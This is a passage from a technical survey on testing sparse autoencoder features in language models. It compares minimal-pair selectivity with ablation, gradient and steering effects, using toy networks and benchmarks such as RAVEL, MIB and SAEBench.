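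Requiring strict invariance can also mean rejecting useful features. One counterexample disproves the claim that a feature always fires on female people, but few uses require so strong a claim. The reasoning study stresses that reasoning and its typical wording are not opposites, and acknowledges that its tests don't rule out features that respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many features. A "female" feature that misses "actress" because of absorption could work well as a monitor when combined with the "actress" feature.

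Reporting two rates is more informative than reporting a single pass or fail: how often the feature fires on markers that weren't used to choose it, and how often it fires when a marker appears without the meaning. A feature that fires on 95% of unseen feminine nouns and names, and on 3% of sentences about ships that use "she", can be labeled "female" for most purposes. If the rates are 10% and 90%, the label should be "feminine pronoun".

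## Does a selective feature matter to what the model does?

If a feature fires on unseen feminine nouns but not when "she" means a ship, the label "female" accurately describes when it fires. A minimal-pair test like this shows that the text affects the feature, but only an experiment on the feature itself can show whether the feature affects the model's output.

### A perfectly selective unit with no effect

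The two experiments can disagree even in a network small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a network reads "She is pleased with", or the same words with "He" or "was", and has to choose between "her" and "his" as the next word. Let $g$ be 1 for "she" and 0 for "he", and let $t$ be 1 for "was" and 0 for "is". The network has three hidden units:

$$h_1 = g \qquad h_2 = g + t \qquad h_3 = t$$

Its output is the score for "her" minus the score for "his":

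$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 4h_2 - 4h_3 - 2$$

A positive $y$ means that the network prefers "her".

| Text | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $y$ | $y$ without unit 1 | $y$ without unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| She was | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −6 |
| He is | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| He was | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −6 |

Unit 1 would pass any test of selectivity, because it responds to gender in every pair and never to tense. But its output weight is zero, so setting it to 0 or 100 doesn't change the network's output. Unit 2 responds equally to gender and tense, which gives it the lowest possible top share for two dimensions, but without it the network predicts "his" even after "She". Unit 3 only subtracts the tense that unit 2 mixes in. A researcher using minimal pairs to find the gender unit would therefore keep unit 1 and discard unit 2.

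Real models can contain units like unit 1 because training does little to remove harmless units. SAEs can contain such features too, since they are trained without regard to the model's output.

### Other ways for an effect to go missing

In the toy network, nothing downstream reads unit 1. A feature that the model does read can also look useless if other features carry the same information. Suppose two units both equal $g$, and the output is

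$$y = 4 \cdot \min(1,\ h_1 + h_2) - 2$$

After "She", the sum is 2 and $y$ is 2. Ablating either unit leaves a sum of 1, so $y$ is still 2, and only ablating both brings it down to −2. Testing the units one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Steering would suggest that each does, because after "He", raising either unit to 1 moves $y$ from −2 to 2. An SAE that splits gender between a pronoun feature and a noun feature could behave the same way.

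A feature can track the output closely without helping to produce it. A model might compute "her" in one place and pass the result both to the output and to a feature that nothing else uses. That feature would predict the next word perfectly, but changing it would not change the output. *From Correlation to Cause* describes features that fire when a particular name belongs to the recipient. In sentences about giving, the model often has to supply the recipient's name, so such a feature could help to produce the name or merely record it. The paper's five-stage method therefore continues from selective activations to causal tests.

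A feature may affect the model's output only in some contexts. A gender feature can change the relative probabilities of "her" and "his" after "She was pleased with", but removing it may make no visible difference after "She was pleased to", where the next word is probably a verb. A null result on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model never uses the feature.

An ablation experiment can also fail because ablating a feature that is already off does nothing. This is a particular risk when researchers choose features by their directions instead of their activations. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes SAE features whose decoder directions match the concept but which almost never fire, because only a few features can be active at once and others usually take those places. Researchers who compared only directions would conclude that the SAE had found the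 concept. An ablation study should therefore report how often each feature was on.

### The dispute over image classifiers

Researchers argued about whether a unit's selectivity is related to its importance in image classifiers several years before they applied SAEs to language models. Morcos and colleagues, who introduced the class-selectivity index to this field, set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's loss on new images rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. In a network for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

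Part of the negative correlation between selectivity and importance may come from differences between layers. Units in later layers were more selective and ablating them did less damage, which would produce a negative correlation across the network even if selectivity and importance were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues examined the layers separately, they found most of the correlation in the early layers and none in the later ones.

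They also averaged the damage over all classes, which can hide a unit's importance to a single class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore measured accuracy for each class separately. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place and had a unit that responded to beds. Ablating that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Ablating a unit that responded to waterfalls halved accuracy for the waterfall class. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablation lowered accuracy by over 10% in at least one class, and ablating more selective units tended to cause larger maximum drops.

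Both studies can be right, because a large drop in one class barely changes the average across hundreds. If accuracy falls by 23 percentage points in one class out of 365, the average falls by about 0.06 points. This explanation works less well for CIFAR-10, where losing a whole class would lower overall accuracy by up to ten points. The maximum drop also somewhat overstates every unit's importance, because the worst of 365 changes will usually be a loss even if the unit has no special role. That bias alone would not explain why the damaged classes matched what the units detected, such as bedrooms for the bed unit.

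Both studies removed units from networks that had learned to work with them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, asked instead whether a network needs to develop selective units at all. They added the average class selectivity of the units to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \cdot \text{mean selectivity}$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, lowering mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network. A different network, trained on CIFAR-10, lost only about 2% in accuracy when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of the usual level. Even the smallest reward for selectivity lowered accuracy, and the largest lowered it to about 25% on Tiny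 ImageNet.

Penalizing selectivity in single units could shift it to directions that combine several units. This matters for SAEs, whose features are directions. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations of units with the highest selectivity and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew, though they were still more selective than the single units.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What the design can show | What it leaves open |
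|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | one unit in a trained network | whether selective units matter more to average performance | damage to single classes, and units with duplicates |
| Zhou and colleagues | one unit in a trained network, scored by class | whether a unit matters to particular classes | whether the network needed to learn such units |
| Leavitt and Morcos | the selectivity of all units during training | whether a network can do well with less selective units | whether an ordinary network uses the selective units it has |

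The dispute therefore arose partly because the studies tested different things. A network may depend on the bed unit it learned even if it could have learned to do without one. For a feature labelled "female", the bed unit result suggests measuring an effect that the label predicts, such as the preference for "her" over "his", because the average error over all text could hide that effect. None of the three studies settles whether selective features matter in language models, and Morcos and colleagues note that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features of the input.

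### Input features and output features

In language models, the features that detect a word often differ from the features that make the model write it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measured both roles for 100 random SAE features from every layer of Google's Gemma 2 models. For each feature, the paper first listed the 20 tokens that the feature's direction would promote if it fed straight into the model's output, a projection known as the logit lens.

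The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear on the list. For the output score, Arad and colleagues amplified the feature while the model processed the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked at the listed token that then ranked highest. With $p$ for that token's probability, $r$ for its rank and $V$ for the size of the vocabulary, they computed

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

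Because the vocabulary is so large, the first factor is close to 1 for any likely token, and the score roughly equals the gain in probability.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to have the opposite. One feature in layer 8 fired on forms of the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

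Selective features may still affect what the model does. The "hair" feature has an input score of zero because it fires on tokens that are not on its list, but it might fire only on words that tend to come before "hair", such as "her long brown", which would make it very selective. The output score is also narrow because it measures only the promotion of 20 listed tokens on one prompt. It might miss an early feature that affects the output by changing what later layers compute.

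The distinction affects where to compare activations in a minimal pair. A comparison at the word "She" favours features that detect the pronoun. Features that make the model write "her" may fire several words later, at "with", where the model predicts the next word. Comparing activations at both words can reveal both kinds of feature.

Arad and colleagues then tested whether choosing features by output score improves steering. They used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether the steered text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The combined score runs from 0 to 2.

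| Features used in Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's reported score for SAE features | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All features, in the new run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement claimed in the paper comes from comparing the filtered features with AxBench's reported scores. Even the unfiltered features scored higher in the new run than in AxBench, perhaps because the instructions were different or the judge was inconsistent. Within the new run, filtering multiplied the score by about 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. Those gains are still useful, although asking the model for the concept worked about twice as well.

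The filtered averages also cover only the features that passed. The filter doesn't help a researcher who needs to steer towards one particular concept if the feature for that concept fails.

### Do SAEs with clearer features steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, compared whole SAEs. They trained 90, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's test of how well feature descriptions predict activations, and measured steering by scoring 100 features from each SAE with the AxBench method.

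The rankings of the SAEs by interpretability and by steering agreed only weakly. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relationship and −1 for opposite rankings, was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Of two SAEs picked at random, the one with the more interpretable features also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The agreement varied with the SAE's sparsity and design. Among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 features active per token, tau was 0.54. It fell to 0.18 at 160 active features and −0.22 at 520, though with only 15 SAEs in the group, the negative value could easily be due to chance. Across SAE designs, tau ranged from −0.20 to 0.42.

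Each SAE contributes one average for interpretability and one for steering, so these figures do not show whether the better-described features within an SAE are also the ones that steer. A description that predicts activations well may also cover two dimensions, as "feminine words in the past tense" does, so a high interpretability score does not establish that a feature is selective. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about a single selective feature. It is better evidence against choosing an SAE for steering by its interpretability score alone.

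Wang and colleagues also proposed choosing features by amplifying each one and measuring the change in the average log-probability of the model's $k$ most likely next tokens. Features that cause a large change in either direction become candidates. Selecting features this way raised the steering score by 52.5% on average compared with selection by output score. The measure doesn't use the feature's label, so it can identify features that affect the model's output, but a further test is needed to establish what each feature does.

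After this selection, interpretability no longer correlated with steering (tau of about 0). Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the gap between the two is widest among the most useful features. Alternatively, the selection itself may have weakened the correlation. If most SAEs contain some features that steer well, keeping only those makes the SAEs' steering scores more alike, which leaves less variation for interpretability to predict.

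### Deleting features for single words

Features for single words are simpler to test, because it is clear what removing one should do. Removing a feature for "chair" should make the model less likely to write "chair". *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* tested this in every layer of seven combinations of model and SAE. The researchers chose features whose decoder direction matched one token's embedding much better than any other token's. At each position where the feature was active, they subtracted its contribution and recorded the change in that token's logit, the score that the model turns into a probability.

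They compared these changes with the effects of deleting other features of similar strength. In 178 of 208 layers, deleting the single-token features lowered the matching logit significantly more. So the directions of these features predict an effect on the output. The researchers did not choose these features by activation, so the result is weaker evidence about features that minimal pairs would find. They did check that all 2,872 features they chose for Llama 3.1 8B fired on the expected token at least once.

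Many of the effects are statistically clear but small. Features for ordinary nouns made up about half of the total, and deleting one lowered the word's logit by 0.063 on average. If the other logits stay the same, this reduces the odds of the word by about 6%. Only 13% of these features changed the logit by more than 0.1. Deleting a feature for numbers lowered the logit by 0.522 on average, which reduces the odds by about 41% under the same assumption, and 58% of the number features changed the logit by more than 0.1.

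The choice of outcome may explain some of the small effects. A feature that detects "chair" fires at the word "chair", and the test measures how likely the model is to write "chair" again as the next word. But the feature might mainly serve to signal to later layers that the text is about furniture. Consistent with this, deleting features in early layers of Gemma 2 2B disturbed the layers that followed much more than deleting features in late layers did, but had a smaller direct effect on the logit. With one set of SAEs, the average logit change grew from −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers to −0.262 in the last.

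The study also reports that the effect depends on the SAE. The researchers counted a token as recovered if its rank at the same layer stayed within about twice its original value after the deletion. On Gemma 3 1B, this happened for 91% of features from one family of SAEs and 68% from another. The researchers interpret high recovery as redundancy, where other features supply the same information. But a token would also keep its rank if the deleted feature had contributed very little. Either way, the result of deleting one SAE's "chair" feature may not hold for its counterpart in another SAE trained on the same model.

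### The same feature in different contexts

Even a feature with a clear effect may not have the same effect everywhere. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual features from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and compared the results. For feature $j$ in context $c$, they recorded the change in the logits of all the tokens in the vocabulary:

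$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \text{logits without feature } j - \text{logits with feature } j$$

Both runs used the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so the SAE's own error could not account for the difference. If the feature always promotes the same words in the same proportions, these lists of changes all point in one direction. To test this, Hoang and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of the $n$ contexts:

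$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{c \ne c'} \cos\bigl(\Delta_j^{(c)}, \Delta_j^{(c')}\bigr)$$

A value of 1 means the direction is the same every time. If removing a feature lowers only "her" in two contexts and only "woman" in a third, one of the three pairs of contexts has a cosine of 1 and the other two have 0, so $C$ is 0.33. The feature relates to the same concept in all three contexts, but the word it affects changes with the sentence.

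The study took one group of features from tasks in which the model has to follow something in the prompt, such as repeating an earlier sequence or translating a word, and another from a task about which country a city is in. Features in the first group had a consistent direction in only 3 of 239 cases, counting a feature once for each task it belongs to. This makes sense for copying, because a feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to promote different words.

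Even in the city task, which involves fixed facts such as "France," only 25 of the 10,632 features with enough data had effects in a single consistent direction. Depending on the SAE, another 14% to 36% had effects with some other simple structure, usually varying along a few directions. For most of the rest, the analysis found no clear pattern.

The label "factual" probably fits many of these features badly. The selection method picked 12,900 features from one of the SAEs, about a fifth of the total, and it is unlikely that so many concern which country a city is in. A feature that contributes little to the task could easily have scattered effects. The study also looked at only one layer of one model, and its categories depend on thresholds. The study is still a good reason to test a feature in several kinds of sentence. For gender, these could include "She was pleased with", where the feature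 should promote "her", and "My sister grew up to be a kind", where it should promote "woman". A change in the predicted word in each sentence would support the label, even if the changes share no single direction.

### When labels do predict effects

The features from the prompt-following tasks also provide some of the best evidence that selecting features by their activations can find causally important ones. Hoang and colleagues chose these features only because they were active in at least 90% of the examples and stayed active across different prompts. They then removed all of a task's selected features at once, using only examples that the model had answered correctly. As a control, they removed the same number of features with similar activation frequency and strength. The table gives the results for the TopK SAE.

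| Task | Features removed | Accuracy without them | Accuracy in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating an earlier sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Finding the label for certain words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Applying a made-up rule | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translating a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The difference was in the same direction for all twelve combinations of task and SAE, though it was sometimes small. For example, with the ReLU SAE, accuracy was 95.7% after removing the five features for repeating a sequence, compared with 98.3% in the control. The researchers removed the features together, so some may have no effect on their own. They also did not require the features to be inactive on other tasks, and several features appeared on more than one list. The result is therefore stronger evidence that activations indicate a feature's importance than that selectivity does.

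Marks and colleagues provide a more direct test of labels with a profession classifier that was trained on male professors and female nurses and had mostly learned gender. They estimated how much each SAE feature affected the classifier's answers and kept the 67 most important. A human reviewer inspected these and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, many because they concerned gender. Ablating the 55 raised the classifier's accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its answers matched the professor's or nurse's gender only 54.0% of the time, close to chance. The reviewer had no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors, so the features' meanings must have been informative about their effects.

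Marks and colleagues first found features that affected the classifier and only then used labels to decide which ones to remove. Their success shows that researchers can use labels to distinguish between the effects of features already known to affect the classifier, but not that a feature chosen only for its selectivity would have had any effect.

### Choosing features by gradient

Drechsel and Herbold state their main conclusion in their title, *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*. Activations show when a feature is on, which is what detection requires. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when a researcher slightly changes the feature, which is closer to what steering requires.

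The two combine naturally in a minimal-pair test. Multiplying a feature's response by its gradient estimates how much of the change in output passes through that feature:

$$\text{effect through feature } i \approx (a_{i,\text{feminine}} - a_{i,\text{masculine}}) \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}$$

For the network at the start of this section, the gender pairs give these results:

| Unit | Response to gender | Gradient | Product |
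|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

The products add up to 4, which is the difference in output between "She" and "He". Units 1 and 2 respond equally to gender, but the gradient shows that only unit 2's response affects the output. The method also takes little compute, because one backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all features, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each one.

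The estimate is exact here only because the output is a weighted sum of the units. In the network with two duplicate units, the output after "She" is at its maximum, so a small change to either unit has no effect and both gradients are zero. A researcher who relied on gradients would reject both units, and so would one who ablated them one at a time. Ablating both units together shows what they do, as does raising one of them after "He".

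## Does changing a selective feature change only one thing?

A feature can respond to gender alone and still change more than gender in the model's output when a researcher steers it. For example, raising a "female" feature after "He was pleased with" might make "her" more likely than "his", but also make the rest of the text more positive or shift it into the past tense. To find out, the researcher measures the effect of steering on gender and on every other dimension of interest.

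The effects of changing each feature can go into the cells of a steering table, which is laid out like the response table.

The two tables can disagree because an SAE uses one set of weights to detect a feature and another to write it back. Suppose a model stores gender in one number and sentiment in another, and a feature has encoder weights (1, 0) and decoder direction (0.8, 0.6). Its activation depends only on gender, so it would look selective in a minimal-pair test. But raising its activation by 5 adds 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3) to the model's activations, which changes sentiment three-quarters as much as gender. Training could produce this mismatch if the feature fires mostly in positive texts, because adding some positive sentiment would help the decoder reconstruct them. Even a direction that contains only gender could have side effects if later layers use gender to predict something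 else.

### Moving Paris to Japan

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for measuring such side effects. It covers five kinds of entity, including cities, Nobel laureates and verbs, each with at least four attributes. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The task is to find the part of the model's activations that holds one attribute and change that attribute without changing the others.

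Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the example of making a model believe that Paris is in Japan while it still gives the language as French. The test would go like this:

1. Run the model on a text about Tokyo, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and record the values of the chosen features at "Tokyo".
2. Run the model on "Paris is in the country of", but give those features their Tokyo values at "Paris".
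3. Check whether the model now answers "Japan".
4. Make the same swap in "People in Paris speak" and check whether the model still answers "French".

This kind of swap is an interchange intervention. It gives each feature a value that the feature has on a real text, whereas setting features to 10, as in the LinguaLens experiments, can push them far outside their normal range.

The cause score is the share of country prompts in which the answer changes to Tokyo's country. The isolation score is the share of prompts about another attribute in which the answer stays the same, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is the mean of the two:

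$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{cause} + \text{isolation}}{2}$$

For example, suppose a swap changes the country in 80% of prompts and leaves the language unchanged in 50%, the continent in 40% and the time zone in 60%. The cause score is then 0.80, the isolation score is 0.50 and the overall score is 0.65.

A useful intervention has to score well above 0.50 overall. Huang and colleagues generally use only prompts that the model answers correctly, so an intervention that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, for an overall score of 0.50. An intervention that completely replaces Paris with Tokyo also scores 0.50 if the two cities differ in every attribute.

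A perfect isolation score may not be desirable either. A country determines its continent, so a model that places Paris in Japan should also place it in Asia to be consistent, but the score counts this as an error. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be inseparable in a model, and regard this as a finding about how the model organises knowledge.

### SAEs and supervised methods

Huang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. Distributed alignment search (DAS) was the strongest. It learns a few directions by making many swaps and adjusting the directions until the target answer changes as intended. A multi-task version also trains the directions to leave the other answers unchanged. The table gives overall percentage scores on entities and prompts that were not in the training data.

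| What the swap replaces | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Selected SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Selected neurons, trained for cause and isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS directions, trained for cause only | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS directions, trained for cause and isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE scored slightly below the 50% that doing nothing would score. However, the SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so some answers may have changed because of these errors and not because the features mixed several attributes. The comparison also favours the supervised methods because they learned from swaps like those in the test, while a simple classifier chose the SAE features by how well they predicted each attribute. The SAE was also small by today's standards, with 16,384 features and a training set of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each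 kind of entity.

Even the best method could not isolate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. Moving Paris to Japan while keeping its language French is therefore one of the hardest cases. Language and continent were easier to separate. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model rather than the methods. Isolation also varied by layer, rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16 for the best method's country directions.

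Karvonen and colleagues made the test fairer to SAEs. They trained a mask to choose the SAE features for each attribute, using examples of both cause and isolation, and applied it to cities and Nobel laureates with three attributes each. SAEs with the standard ReLU design scored lower than all the others. The best were Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of detail at once, at least among SAEs with the usual number of active features. As an upper reference point, a supervised method that combined DAS with a mask scored 0.87. (The 60.1% and 65.6% in the table come from a different model and more attributes, so the figures are not comparable.)

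SAEs that are easy to interpret may be worse at separating attributes. The RAVEL scores tended to be highest for SAEs with more than 400 features active at once, but people usually find SAEs with 20 to 200 active features more interpretable. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that greater sparsity forces several concepts into one feature. They also found that wider SAEs did worse on several measures of concept separation for most designs, though not for Matryoshka SAEs.

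*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), applies similar swaps to other tasks. One task uses multiple-choice science questions, with the hypothesis that the model first works out the position of the correct answer and then retrieves its letter. Suppose the correct answer is second in the original question and third in another, and the two questions use different letters. Swapping in only the position from the other question should make the model give the original question's third letter, while swapping in the answer's letter should make it give the other question's correct letter. An intervention that mixes up the two variables will often produce the wrong letter.

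In Gemma-2-2B, swapping the answer had the predicted result 88% of the time with DAS, 82% with selected neurons and 70% with selected SAE features, averaged over layers. Across the benchmark, SAE features were no better than neurons. A supervised method is usually the better choice when researchers know which concept they want to change and have examples of it. SAEs may still be useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for.

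These benchmarks let each method select a group of features, so they don't measure the side effects of any single feature. Huang and colleagues found that replacing more features generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score.

### Steering four concepts

Tense and sentiment are closer to the usual dimensions of minimal pairs than the attributes of cities are. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues generated 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar, a set of rules for combining words and phrases. They labelled every sentence for four concepts with eleven values in total:

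- voice: active or passive
- tense: present or past
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
- domain: news, science, fantasy or other

For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.

The researchers ran these sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and trained several types of SAE on the activations. They then repeated the training with sentences in which science and positive sentiment occurred together more and more often, up to a correlation of 1. A good method should still find separate features for the two concepts as long as some sentences contain one without the other.

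These SAEs had high disentanglement but low completeness, and a classifier typically needed about ten features per concept. Most methods, including supervised probes, became less accurate once the correlation in the training data exceeded about 0.5.

Sparse shift autoencoders were an exception and remained stable until the correlation reached 1. They learn from the differences between the activations of two sentences, so they suit paired texts, although the researchers paired sentences at random here. The researchers also trained these SAEs on the last layer and the others on a middle layer, so the training method may not be the only reason for the better result.

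For the steering experiments, Mueller and colleagues chose one feature for each of the eleven values. They trained a probe for each value on the model's last layer and used gradients to find the SAE feature that contributed most to the probe's output. They then set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data and used last-layer probes to measure how the probabilities of all the values changed.

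Write $e_{ij}$ for the absolute change in the log probability of value $j$ when the researcher steers with the feature chosen for value $i$. The two scores are

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{e_{ii}}{\sum_j e_{ij}} \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{e_{ii}}{\sum_j e_{ji}}$$

The sums include only values of the other three concepts, because steering towards positive sentiment should make negative sentiment less likely. Selectivity compares a feature's effect on its own value with its effects on other concepts. Independence compares a value's response to its own feature with its responses to the features for other concepts.

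The table gives the mean and highest scores for SAEs trained on data with a correlation of 0.1.

| Model and SAE | Mean selectivity | Highest | Mean independence | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, ReLU | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-70M, TopK | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-70M, sparse shift | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 0.25 | 1.16 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
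| Gemma-2-2B, TopK | 0.25 | 1.21 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B, sparse shift | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

These scores are ratios, not percentages, so a feature with no side effects would have infinite selectivity because the denominator would be zero. For a sentiment feature, the denominator has eight terms (two for voice, two for tense and four for domain), so a feature that changed everything equally would score 1/8, or 0.125. A score of 0.25 means that the eight side effects add up to four times the intended effect, so on average each is half as large as the intended effect.

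The formula somewhat overstates side effects, because it counts a shift in tense twice, once for "past" and once for "present". Still, side effects half as large as the intended effect would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to change only sentiment.

The best features did much better. A sentiment feature with a selectivity of 1.16 would have side effects about 11% as large as its main effect, on average. But each maximum is the best of only eleven features, so it shows that relatively clean steering is possible for at least one value, not that it is common. Some of the highest independence scores are also low. A score of 0.47 means that the features for other concepts together move a value about twice as much as its own feature does.

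Dense activation does not explain the low scores. About half of the ReLU SAEs' features were active at a time, far more than in most SAEs, but Gemma's TopK SAE had the same average selectivity and independence with fewer than 1% of its features active. Correlations in the training data also don't seem to be the main cause. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 left the selectivity of Gemma's ReLU SAE at 0.25 and changed its independence only from 0.21 to 0.23. The same increase raised the selectivity of the sparse shift autoencoder on Pythia from 0.33 to 0.62.

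### Why additive effects are not independent effects

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of the features' separate effects. The sum predicted the result almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00 in every reported case (1 means the predictions are exact).

These features combine neatly even though they have many side effects. The table shows changes in log-odds for an invented example with two features.

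| Feature raised | Effect on positive sentiment | Effect on past tense |
|---|---|---|
| "positive" | +3 | +1 |
| "past" | +2 | +4 |
| both | +5 | +5 |

The effects are additive, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 1 + 4 = 5. But they are not independent, because the "positive" feature also makes the past tense more likely, and the "past" feature also makes the sentiment more positive. If the effects were independent, these side effects (+1 and +2) would be zero.

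Conversely, the "past" feature might have no effect on sentiment by itself but double the effect of the "positive" feature. Steering one feature at a time would then show no side effect on sentiment, but steering both would change it by +6 instead of the predicted +3. A feature that responds to tense only in negative sentences shows the same kind of interaction.

Mueller and colleagues interpret additivity as evidence that the features act on separate parts of the model's activations. The result does not require that. Suppose that later layers and the probe together work like a weighted sum, with weights $w$, and that steering adds directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ to the activations. Then the joint effect is

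$$w \cdot (d_1 + d_2) = w \cdot d_1 + w \cdot d_2$$

This holds for any two directions, even identical ones, so additivity may show only that the model responds almost linearly to these changes.

Additive effects are still useful because they are predictable. If the effects also grow in proportion to the steering strength, a researcher can use one feature to cancel another's side effect. In the example, raising "positive" by one unit and lowering "past" by a quarter of a unit changes sentiment by 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and tense by 1 − 1 = 0. The correction works only for side effects the researcher has measured, and it may introduce new ones in other dimensions.

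### Does this show that selective features have broad effects?

The toy example with two sets of weights shows that a feature can be selective in its activations and still change several things at once, but this study does not quite show that the steered features did so. The high disentanglement score is an average over an SAE's features, whereas the researchers chose the steered features by their gradients. That choice was reasonable, since the features that detect a concept often differ from those that make the model express it. But a feature with a large gradient for sentiment may also respond to tense, in which case side effects would be expected. A direct test would measure both kinds of selectivity for the same features and check whether those with selective activations also have selective effects.

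The features were also chosen only for their effect on the target. Among ten features that affect sentiment, the one with the largest effect may not be the one with the fewest side effects. The RAVEL results suggest that this matters, because DAS scored higher when its training took isolation into account. The low averages therefore apply to one common way of choosing a steering feature, and a search for features with few side effects might find better ones in the same SAE.

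Steering at five times the highest activation, which is far beyond anything the model normally processes, could also cause side effects that weaker steering would not. But if the model's response is close to linear, as the additivity suggests, weaker steering would shrink the intended effect and the side effects by about the same proportion. Mueller and colleagues also varied the strength for science and positive sentiment in Gemma and found that steering one often left the other almost unchanged, so strong steering does not always have side effects.

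The formula can penalise strong steering because log probabilities, unlike log-odds, can't rise above zero, though they can fall without limit. Suppose a probe starts with equal probabilities for the three sentiments and for the two tenses. Steering makes it certain that the sentiment is positive and 99% sure that the tense is past, with no other effects. The log probability of "positive" rises by 1.10, the most it can. The log probability of "past" rises by 0.68, while that of "present" falls by 3.91. The selectivity is then 1.10/4.59 = 0.24, close to Gemma's average, even though steering has affected only one other concept.

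All these effects were measured by probes on the last layer, and the text the model writes may not change in the same way. A shift in a probe's output may be too small to change even one word. The probes are reasonable to use on ordinary sentences, where they were accurate and did not confuse the concepts. After extreme steering, however, a probe may react to any large change that overlaps with its direction. Steering random features by the same amount would show how much of the measured side effect comes from this.

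In one of the study's examples of generated text, the researchers steered Gemma towards science, and it continued "Once upon a time" with a girl who had congenital heart disease. When they used an SAE trained on sentences in which science and positive sentiment always occurred together, the text was about "a brave little girl" with a heart condition. The word "brave" may come from the positive sentiment, but one continuation is not much evidence.

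Finally, the artificial sentences have exact labels, but their language is narrow. A single phrase in the grammar often expresses two concepts, as in "the evil sorcerer", which is both fantasy and negative. A feature that promotes this phrase would affect domain and sentiment together, even if the two labels are uncorrelated across the dataset. Ordinary text contains such phrases too, but it also has many other ways to express each concept separately. The averages of 0.25 and 0.21 may therefore not apply to SAEs trained on ordinary text. The study still shows that good activation scores for a whole SAE don't guarantee that steering with its features will change only one concept.

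### Side effects in generated text

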